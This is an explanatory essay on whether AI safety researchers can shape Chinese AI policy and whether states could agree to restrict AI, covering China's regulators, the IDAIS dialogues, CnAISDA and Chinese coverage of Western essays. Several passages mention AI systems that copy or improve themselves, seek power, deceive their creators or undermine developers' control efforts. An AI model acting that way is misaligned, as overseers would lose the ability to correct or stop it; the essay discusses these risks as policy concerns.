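# Can AI safety researchers influence Chinese government policy, and could states agree to restrict AI?

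## How China makes AI policy and what restricting AI could mean

The United States and China build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence. Scientists in both countries have warned that future systems could do harm on a very large scale. AI safety researchers, who work in universities, laboratories, institutes and non-profits, study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it.

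Whether AI safety researchers, Chinese or foreign, can change what the Chinese government does about AI depends on who makes the decisions, whom those people listen to, and what else they want. Whether China, the United States and other countries could agree to restrict AI is a separate question, though the two are often confused. It depends on what each country would gain and give up, and on whether each could tell if the others cheated.

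Even if AI safety researchers can influence Chinese policy, states might not agree to restrict AI. Chinese officials might adopt strict rules at home but refuse a treaty, or sign an international text for reasons that have little to do with safety. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) raised the possibility that China had such reasons for signing the Bletchley Declaration, a November 2023 statement on AI risks that the United States and the European Union also signed. The declaration imposed no new duties, and signing it kept China from losing its seat in international rule-making.

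The two questions connect at one point, because Chinese officials would have to carry out any agreement their leaders signed. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the literature on AI treaties for treating signatories as "abstract geopolitical variables" and says few proposals consider how they would fare in Zhongnanhai, the compound in Beijing where the Party leadership works.

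### The technology

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, computers adjust these numbers step by step using text, images and other data. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Training an AI model takes processing power, or compute, which engineers measure in chips or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). If a company runs 10,000 chips for 100 days and each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the training run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips would reach the same total in 200 days, so limiting the size of a training run is different from limiting its pace. Compute is scarce in China, partly because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is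 adapting to the shortage.

Chinese developers have increasingly released open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and modify. The leading US companies OpenAI and Anthropic keep theirs private, as Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* notes. This matters for any restriction because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already copied.

Chinese official texts include the idea of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, drafters wrote in a 2024 safety framework that they could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control.

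One way people fear this could happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement and each generation shortens the wait for the next. Gao Wen, who directs a major Chinese AI laboratory, and his coauthors argued in 2021 that such a process would end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, says recursive self-improvement may require supervisors who now watch how people use AI to watch how companies develop it. The end point that worries people most is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks.

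### Who decides

The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's inner circle under Xi Jinping, is at the top of China's AI policymaking. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) singles out two of its members. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds posts in the Party commissions for national security and for cyberspace, so a warning about AI sent through those commissions can reach Xi quickly. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and the national science and technology agenda, and roughly speaking, he promotes growth while Cai promotes control.

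Ding and the other vice premiers sit on the State Council, China's cabinet, which issued the country's first national AI plan in 2017. Below this level, several bodies share responsibility for AI policy. The following summarizes Asia Society's map of their powers.

| Body | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data security and algorithms; the registration of generative AI services |
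| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment and computing infrastructure |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial policy and technical standards |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research funding and innovation strategy |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's position in international talks |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Cybercrime and network security; intelligence |
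| People's Liberation Army | Military uses, through a separate chain |

No body on the list both specialises in judging the risks of frontier models and has authority over the others' policy areas. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a version of it in Washington too. One result is that China's diplomats could not, on their own, keep a treaty promise about data centres, because the Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the rank to direct the NDRC, the CAC or the army.

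The technical detail comes from TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance. It wrote the standards that developers follow to comply with the generative AI rules, and since 2024 it has published a yearly AI Safety Governance Framework. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, note that the framework is not binding but may preview future standards and regulations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a way for the CAC to stay involved while it holds back from new binding rules. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety, which the newsletter AI Safety in China interprets as a sign that national safety standards may arrive sooner.

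Outside government, academics have more influence on Chinese AI policy than executives. According to Sheehan, professors fill China's advisory bodies and officials consult them on drafts, whereas technology companies dominate the policy debate in the United States. A separate Carnegie Endowment study (2025) names Xue Lan of Tsinghua University as an important outside adviser to the State Council.

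State-backed laboratories, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, do much of the technical work. In February 2025, these laboratories and several other institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA is a network that does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build the frontier models. They also lobby, but more quietly than their American rivals.

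### Control and growth

The CAC wrote China's first binding AI rules. Its March 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms required platforms to give users some say over personalised feeds and to promote "positive energy". A regulation on deepfakes followed in January 2023 and required labels and real-name registration. In July 2023 the CAC, the NDRC and five other bodies issued interim measures on generative AI, and companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 the year before. Providers have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes much of the tougher enforcement that followed to the labelling rules. China still has no general AI law, as the law firm Chang Tsi & Partners noted in *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (1 December 2026), but the NDRC says it is speeding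 up work on legislation.

In these texts, the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it can refer to a runaway AI, a hacked server or a chatbot that discusses the Tiananmen protests. Sheehan writes that the "safety/security evaluations" in the early rules were meant to stop politically sensitive content and breaches of citizens' economic and social rights. Extreme risks entered policy later. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a policy on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and named "operational loss of control" among the dangers.

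In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that China's AI rules tighten and loosen depending on how the country's leaders see their own position. In their account, leaders have wanted both control and growth since 2017, but they use AI to drive growth and leave companies room when they feel technologically weak, and reassert control when they feel strong.

From 2017 to early 2020, China's leaders felt that the country was behind in AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology led AI policy, regulation was minimal, and China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. By 2020 Chinese companies dominated the facial recognition market, and many in the Party believed that the country had caught up. The economy grew 8.4 per cent in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) replaced the ministry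 as the leading agency and wrote its rules on algorithms and deepfakes. Regulators also fined Alibaba $2.8 billion as part of a wider campaign against technology companies.

That confidence ended with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, in a year when growth fell to 3.1 per cent and the United States imposed its chip controls. The CAC's first draft on generative AI, in April 2023, required developers to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the final text three months later was milder. The NDRC, which is responsible for the economy, signed it second after the CAC, and in China the order of signatures reflects the signatories' power.

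Then in early 2025 DeepSeek, a small company attached to a hedge fund, released a model that came close to the best American ones. Confidence returned, but the economy stayed weak, and venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter. Singer and Sheehan thought this was the first time since 2017 that the two drivers, confidence and the economy, had diverged, and they declined to predict which would influence policy more.

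Their own figures fit the theory a little less neatly than that. In the first period, policy stayed loose and leaders believed China was behind in technology, but the economy was growing at about 6.5 per cent a year. Technological confidence therefore matches the policy in all three completed periods, and economic strength in only two. Three periods is also a very small sample. The 2020–2022 campaign wrecked the private tutoring industry too, which suggests that some of the severity towards technology companies had little to do with AI. Still, the account explains why the same proposal could have been received very differently in 2021 and in 2023.

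Since then, the government seems to have pursued growth and safety together rather than alternating between them. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the NDRC, the agency that pressed for growth in 2023, promised legislation to supervise AI from development through to use, and said that developers should disclose accidents and vulnerabilities. He also promised trial zones in which companies may make mistakes, according to SBS's *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, a South Korean news report.

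The National Data Administration's draft rules of the same month are similar. They would ease access to training data and forbid AI companies to generate content that endangers national security, with lighter liability for companies that took reasonable precautions, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate and might outrun human control, but a page later it calls the promotion of AI innovation the first priority. Fear of mass unemployment has given officials another reason for caution. Sheehan writes in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* that this fear has "shot up" over the past two years.

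### Official talks and unofficial dialogue

Countries discuss these questions through official and unofficial talks. Official talks, known as Track 1, bring together people who can make commitments for their states. The first US–Chinese round on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial talks, known as Track 2, bring together scholars, scientists and former officials. They cannot make such commitments, but they can try out ideas that a diplomat could not raise and learn what the other side means by its terms. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint statements since 2023, are Track 2 talks.

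In China, the government and outside experts are not clearly separate. The Foreign Ministry relies on outside institutes for expertise, above all one at Tsinghua. Xue Lan leads that institute, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is its honorary dean. A Chinese professor who attends an unofficial meeting may well brief the ministry afterwards. This makes the meeting more useful, but it also means the participants are less independent.

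### Five levels of restriction

"Restricting AI" can mean anything from a hotline to a worldwide ban. The options can be roughly ranked by how much a state would have to give up.

1. States warn each other of serious AI accidents or attacks. Xi and President Trump agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel that would serve for this. Each side gives up some secrecy: it has to admit that a system has failed, and a warning also tells the other side how much its monitors can see. Nobody has to build less.

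2. States adopt common standards for testing, so that both measure the same dangerous abilities and draw the line in the same place. Each gives up the right to be sole judge of its own models, and perhaps some access to them. Asia Society describes the difficulty. Chinese researchers say that they cannot assess a system's safety without access to it, and in Washington that can sound like a request for American technology. The United States also plans to keep its own benchmark for cyber abilities classified.

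3. States forbid certain uses. The nearest example is the understanding of November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that accepts such a ban gives up a military or intelligence option but keeps the technology behind it, and can go back on its word quickly.

4. States limit the pace or size of training, with a cap on the FLOP in a single run, for instance, or on the chips in a data centre. Slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it also goes by the name of pacing. The sacrifice here is capability itself, with the commercial and military advantage that comes with it. The state would probably also have to let outsiders check its data centres, or trust them to accept its word.

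5. States halt work on superintelligence. Each gives up the largest prize that its leaders may believe the technology offers, for as long as the halt lasts, and has to be confident that no rival is carrying on in secret. They would also need to agree on where ordinary progress stops and the forbidden kind begins, before anyone has built the thing in question.

A government can do much of the second and third on its own. China already requires security assessments from developers of large language models, and it could ban a particular use at any time. Unless its leaders come to fear their own AI systems more than a rival's, a government will find the fourth and fifth harder to justify alone, because a rival that kept training would take the lead. A researcher who persuaded only the Chinese government might therefore win stricter tests and a few bans, but before agreeing to cap training, Chinese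 leaders would almost certainly want the United States to accept a cap too.

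## The view that safety researchers can influence Beijing

Several people who follow Chinese AI policy closely think researchers can win such changes. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has made the most detailed case, and many of the scientists who attend the International Dialogues on AI Safety act on the same belief. So does Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation founded by Brian Tse, which brings Chinese and foreign safety researchers together. On this view, Chinese experts read and debate foreign work, then pass on whatever suits China to officials who need help writing rules.

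### How an idea becomes a rule

To find out who shapes Chinese AI rules, Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traced individual clauses back to their origins. He describes the process as a funnel with four layers. The first is a change in the world that seems to call for a rule. In the second, officials interpret the change through Party ideology and the priorities of Xi Jinping, who sets a general direction and leaves the details to others. In the third, scholars, journalists, think tanks and company researchers debate what to do, and most foreign ideas come in at this point. In the fourth, ministries turn some of the proposals into binding rules. Sheehan says that in practice, proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

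The regulation on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, went through all four. It began with Toutiao, a news app whose software chose stories to match each reader's interests. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of its parent company ByteDance, told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not teach its users values. The Party had always been able to hold some person responsible for which stories led the news, but Toutiao had handed that choice to an algorithm. The Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published a rebuttal that month, and in April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to suspend downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

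After one company was punished, the CAC still had to work out what the rules should be, and it knew far more about censorship than about machine learning. In early 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a body of companies, universities and state institutions, to study recommendation algorithms. A think tank under the industry ministry, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), led the work. The group held workshops and drafted technical requirements, which had become an official certification by 2020. That December the Party's Central Committee put recommendation algorithms on its list of internet problems that needed new laws.

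A different complaint came from outside the government in September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of food-delivery riders. Two companies controlled 98 per cent of the market, and their algorithms set delivery times so short that riders ran red lights to meet them. The reporters relied on Chinese sociologists who had surveyed riders for years and had built on American scholarship about algorithms and culture. Readers were furious. The CAC's draft regulation, published in August 2021, included a duty to protect workers whose pay and schedules depend on an algorithm. Advisers who helped with the drafting told Sheehan that this duty was included because of the article and the outcry.

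Experts could also influence the regulation during drafting. Chinese regulators may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation and ask some to write passages. The CAC circulates a draft among its own bureaus and then among other ministries, publishes it for comment, and consults the ministries again before it issues the final text. During the consultations on this regulation, one expert pointed to New York City's public directory of the algorithms that city agencies use, and the final regulation created a registry of companies' algorithms. Sheehan is not certain that New York was the source, because a Chinese law professor, Liu Deliang, had called for a registry in 2016.

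If the idea did come from New York, China changed it considerably. New York's directory lets citizens see how their government uses algorithms, while China's registry mainly lets the government see how companies use them. In 2023 Chinese regulators began refusing to accept filings for generative AI models until they were satisfied that the models were safe, which made the registry work rather like a licence.

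Companies can use the same route. In 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat, proposed replacing the word "deepfake" with the milder "deep synthesis". The CAC adopted the term in its next regulation, along with Tencent's much wider definition, so the rules covered AI-written text and image enhancement as well as swapped faces. The proposal may have influenced the regulation and helped bring more of Tencent's own business under it, though Sheehan thinks regulators may have planned broad rules anyway.

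In both cases officials had already decided to act because they wanted control over online content, and outsiders changed what the rules covered. The riders' clause also fitted Xi's campaign for "common prosperity". The police often detained the leaders of riders' strikes, so the government was much more willing to hear the complaint from a magazine than from the workers. Someone worried about losing control of AI would therefore probably do best to work through respected Chinese experts and connect the danger to something the Party already fears.

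### Scientists with access to the leadership

Elite scientists raised the alarm about extreme risks well before the public took an interest. Sheehan finds the first hint of this concern in policy in September 2021, when a Ministry of Science and Technology expert committee chaired by Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, published ethical norms for AI. The norms called for AI to always remain under human control, but they were non-binding and came from one ministry. In October 2023, Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative that made the same demand in nearly the same words.

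That month Xue also co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of human extinction and asked large technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Another co-author was Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Graduates of the elite class he founded at Tsinghua now run some of China's leading AI start-ups.

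Some Chinese scientists have briefed the leadership in person. Gao Wen, who warned in 2021 of runaway self-improvement, has lectured the Politburo on AI. Zheng Nanning did the same in April 2025, at only the second Politburo study session on the subject. Three months later, at a conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that AI systems that improve themselves could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Their public warnings don't show what they told the Politburo, and Gao said in 2024 that human-level general AI was a distant possibility. Still, the leadership has twice chosen to learn about AI from scientists who take loss of control seriously, though it is harder to show that this changed any decision.

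### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Chinese scientists have signed some of their starkest warnings at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao, Bengio, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, convened the first meeting in October 2023. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, which lists the statements and signatories of the first four meetings.

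| Dialogue | What the signatories asked for | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance | Andrew Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines for AI development | Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng (chief executive of Zhipu AI), Li Hang (head of research at ByteDance) |
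| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification | Yao, Xue, Fu, Zeng, Tang Jie (chief scientist of Zhipu AI) |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, AI that is safe by design | Yao, Zhang Yaqin, Xue, Fu, Wei Kai (CAICT), Zhu Yibo (co-founder of StepFun), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |

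A fifth dialogue followed in London in 2026. It was about the loss of control over increasingly autonomous AI systems, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*.

The best-known proposal, in the Beijing statement, was to ban the development of AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, or deceive their creators. The ban would also have covered systems that help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. If TC260 is right that AI has begun to improve itself, the industry may already have developed a kind of system the proposal would ban.

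Prohibitions like these require someone to judge whether a system has the forbidden ability. In Venice, the signatories put the burden of proof on developers. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, a developer would have to show its own country's authorities that a system would not cross the lines, and states could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories also wanted an international body to coordinate standards and verification. They had a new reason for urgency because they believed some existing AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their developers' efforts to control them.

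Who signs these statements for the Chinese side can affect whether they reach policymakers. The Chinese signatories at Oxford were scientists from universities and research institutes. Wei Kai, who signed in Shanghai, directs the AI institute at CAICT, the think tank that led the CAC's study of recommendation algorithms. He also chairs a working group in the alliance that carried out the study. Someone in his position can take a proposal from a dialogue to people who help write Chinese rules. Companies are less well represented, and nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba signed any of the first four statements.

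After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say the officials in Beijing were enthusiastic. This is encouraging, but it did not commit the officials to anything.

Some signatories speak more bluntly on their own. Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he has signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Xi praised Yao's scientific work in a public letter in 2024, after Yao had signed the first two statements, so Chinese scientists do not seem to lose the leadership's favour by giving such warnings.

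### CnAISDA and its members

When Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes in November 2023, several of these experts wanted a Chinese one. During 2024, groups in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role, and some set up websites claiming to represent the Chinese institute. CnAISDA emerged from this contest and launched alongside the Paris AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the launch as a victory for a small group that had spent years warning about catastrophic risks.

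The members of the network stay independent, so the government did not have to choose one over the others. Tsinghua is at the centre, and CnAISDA uses its address and telephone number. CAICT is also a member. The China Center for Information Industry Development, an arm of the industry ministry, is a more surprising member because it has little record in AI. It may have been included to represent the interests of economic development.

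The leaders include Yao, Xue, Zeng and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Fu Ying has been the main public spokesperson, although her name did not appear on the website in mid-2025.

CnAISDA's founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". But CnAISDA had few resources for setting them. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred staff. Its website was only in English, and Singer and colleagues concluded that CnAISDA existed mainly to represent China abroad. They thought the government probably backed it more to secure a place in international talks than out of worry about AI. The organisers also seem to have adapted the name to the audience, since safety comes before development in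 English and after it in Chinese.

According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, CnAISDA still had no staff, budget or testing programme after the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, although an NDRC official had by then publicly confirmed that the government supported it.

CnAISDA reissued a set of company safety commitments at the conference under its own name. Seventeen Chinese companies had signed the original version in December 2024, and it closely followed the pledges that AI companies from several countries had made in Seoul that May. DeepSeek signed the first version but not the second. The Chinese companies that signed the Seoul pledges had not fulfilled them, so China had adopted the wording of foreign safety policy faster than the practice.

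The work of CnAISDA's members is better evidence for the view. At the same conference, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Until then, Chinese evaluators had done little to test whether models deceive strategically or help with weapons of mass destruction. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software written by the British institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, remarked on how close the work had come to American and British evaluations.

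Concordia AI's people also work in the other direction. Kwan Yee Ng, for instance, helped write the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that Bengio leads. None of this exchange needed a treaty. Singer and colleagues think safety practices that spread this way, through institutions rooted in each country, may last longer than formal international arrangements.

### Western essays in Chinese media

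Foreign ideas also reach China without arranged meetings. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 mainland Chinese sources about four Western essays predicting superintelligence within a few years.

- "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argues for a vast American government project to keep the lead in AI.
- "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states could deter one another from building superintelligence.
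- "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, imagines a race between the United States and China.
- "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, surveys the risks of powerful AI and names the Chinese Communist Party as one of the threats.

The last two drew more than twenty Chinese articles each and, by the author's estimate, over a million readers. "Superintelligence Strategy" drew six articles. Most writers summarised or translated the essays seriously, and 85 per cent took no position on their content. Some of the best summaries came from specialist WeChat accounts with millions of followers.

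However, the sources left out much of the politics. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four essays, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, and only 18 per cent of those covering Amodei's essay did. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published an almost complete translation of Amodei's essay but omitted the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities" in its translation.

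The author thinks individual writers and editors probably made these cuts on their own initiative. The originals are freely accessible in China, and some Chinese sources discuss the passages about China openly, which would be odd if the state had ordered their removal. Editors may also have judged that their readers cared more about new technology than about geopolitics.

An earlier analysis cited by AI Frontiers also attributes the cuts to self-censorship. It covers nine Chinese pieces from the first days after "AI 2027" appeared in April 2025. An article that ran on Sina Finance and on The Paper, a state media outlet, gave the essay's timeline but removed every event involving China. One blogger kept those events but called China "East Big". Another writer retold nearly the whole scenario, including Taiwan and the theft of AI models, but labeled it science fiction. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer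 site, readers argued about the forecast at length. Some suspected it was meant to sway American policy, and many resented its portrayal of China.

AI Frontiers infers that the Chinese state has no settled position on superintelligence, so Western ideas could still influence it. It also infers that Chinese developers are less likely to build powerful systems without having heard of loss of control, and that unofficial dialogues can skip the basics. These inferences are reasonable, but the study counted articles and page views and could not show that officials read any of the articles. AI Frontiers relies on Sheehan for the link to policy.

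The cuts also matter for the second question, whether states could agree to limits. In "AI 2027", the race pushes both countries to cut corners on safety even after warning signs appear. Readers of the trimmed version learn that AI might escape human control, but not why two frightened governments might keep developing it anyway. They are therefore better prepared to discuss safety tests than limits that both countries would have to keep.

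### What the view does not claim

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, does not think that foreigners can steer Chinese policy. He expects each country's most important decisions to come from within and to follow its own self-interest. He doubts that the two countries could currently reach a binding agreement with real force. He says that Chinese experts readily adapt American policy ideas, and he wishes that Americans would do the same with Chinese ones. If Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, he would end the talks, because he thinks nobody does safety work well as a half-hearted concession.

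Foreign researchers can still supply work that Chinese colleagues find useful. Frontier AI safety research is newer in China, and Sheehan thinks that tests for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens or evading operators, are among the most valuable things the two countries could exchange. A foreigner who publishes a good test for deception has some reason to hope that a Chinese laboratory will try it. For the test to become compulsory, Chinese experts would have to recommend it and a ministry would have to want it. Critics of this view think there are too few such experts to count on.

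## The view that outsiders have little influence, and the limits of recruiting researchers with state ties

Sceptics accept much of Sheehan's account of how Chinese rules come about. In *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a Chinese writer argued that the government relies on expert opinion and that Chinese elites tend to take ideas seriously, but that the experts did not see AI as a possible catastrophe. If an American president raised the danger and China's experts called it Western craziness, the writer argued, the leadership would believe its experts. The writer compared the president's warning to a Saudi king asking Washington to restrict social media to prevent the end times.

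The post dates from about mid-2023, since a reader's comment describes the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from that May as recent. Some of the sceptics' claims have held up better than others since then.

### How small the field is

The writer guessed in 2023 that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates. Fewer than ten people worked on technical alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what their makers intend. Most of those with jobs belonged to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The writer thought this did harm, because many Chinese people distrust anyone who professes altruism. *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) describes a similar cynicism about other people's motives, but it is weak support because alkjash left China at age four and offers the essay as intuition and anecdote.

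The field has grown since then. Nathan Labenz, an American podcast host, spent two weeks in China in July 2026 and described the visit in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. According to a Concordia AI database he cites, Chinese researchers published a couple of papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. He estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred a month. In Beijing he attended the opening of an AI safety hub at Tsinghua University, where speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London as their models. Most of the people he met in the field were professors at Chinese universities.

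AI safety jobs in China are still scarce. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes talented people in Beijing who want to work on AI safety full-time but can find only underfunded doctoral places and a handful of jobs, so for most of them it remains a hobby. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Company employees told them that project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities because slowing the development cycle would cost too much. CMLKevin and Sun run a Chinese safety community and were looking for partners and donations, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but their account fits ChinaTalk's.

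The sceptics were probably right about the size of the field in 2023, but their claim about expatriates is now out of date. People in China still have few options for paid work in AI safety.

### Whether researchers mean it

Sceptics on LessWrong also argued in 2023 that warnings in Chinese papers meant little, because Chinese scientists had learned which phrases Western journals like and a sentence about AI risk could be another of them. They thought official statements were public relations. These claims are hard to test, because a signature doesn't show whether the signer was sincere or just being polite. Better evidence comes from what Chinese people tell a Chinese audience and where they put their money and staff.

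Chinese-language texts provide evidence against the sceptics. TC260 included its warning about self-improving AI in a framework for Chinese developers. In November 2026, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down, though, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view.

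The same blogger had earlier published a post titled "The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China". In November, he had the impression that Chinese AI companies were starting to expect human-level AI, but not yet superintelligence. If he is right, they won't accept the premise of an argument that starts from superintelligence.

Shortly before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, Kyle Chan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, wrote that neither China's political leaders nor the founders of its AI companies warn of extinction as some Americans do. They worry more about false videos of leaders, chatbots that discuss Tiananmen, and social unrest. One reason, according to Chan's *China is scared of AI*, is that Chinese companies, though also working on recursive self-improvement, are short of compute and believe it is a long way from taking off. Policymakers seem to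 share that belief. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ in fundamental ways, so two people can agree on the phrase "safe AI" and mean different things.

Some of the calm also comes from trust in the state's power to intervene. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes how Beijing might respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, cutting off the internet and arresting those responsible. Labenz heard from people who were comfortable with open-weight releases because they believed the authorities could remove a dangerous model from Chinese networks. He thinks this might work inside China but would not remove copies abroad.

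One exchange from his trip shows how hard it is to judge from the way people talk how seriously they take AI risk. He asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the chance of doom over lunch. The professor said no, and asked whether Americans really did that. A sceptic might take the answer as indifference, but the professor may simply have found it an odd topic for lunch. Staffing at the companies is stronger evidence for the sceptics, because a company with five people on alignment probably does not expect to lose control of its next model.

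### Pay and status

As a remedy, the writer proposed in 2023 to pay researchers more than the going rate and let them tell their friends. The writer guessed that top machine-learning graduates in China started at $100,000 or more a year, and that competent people from less famous universities could be hired for about $30,000. The writer expected high pay to give the field prestige, which would change elite opinion and, in time, policy. The writer valued this effect more than any technical results the researchers might produce.

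High pay also attracts people who will leave when something else pays better, and it does not make them more willing to advise restraint. But if officials mainly lack experts to consult, it may not matter much why those experts entered the field. In 2026, ChinaTalk similarly called the main bottleneck material rather than ideological.

### Why foreign money could backfire

The richest potential donors are abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety and expects the total to pass $1 billion next year. China has 539 billionaires but no comparable funder. Its charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Companies gave 77 per cent of the Chinese total, mostly to established causes such as health and education. Much of the American field began when a few people with an unpopular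 idea found one wealthy patron, and a Chinese researcher has little chance of doing the same.

Foreign donors face a legal barrier in China's law on overseas non-governmental organisations, which was passed in 2016 and took effect on 1 January 2017. Under this law, which the public-security authorities enforce, a foreign non-profit must register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner. Mark Sidel, the law professor interviewed in Kuo's *Transcript* (2025), has written about how the security state came to be central to managing these groups. According to research cited by ChinaTalk, many Chinese non-profits used to get 80 to 90 per cent of their money from abroad, but within a few years of the law they got that share from domestic sources. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing would probably not allow large-scale foreign funding even if it fully accepted the case for reducing AI risk.

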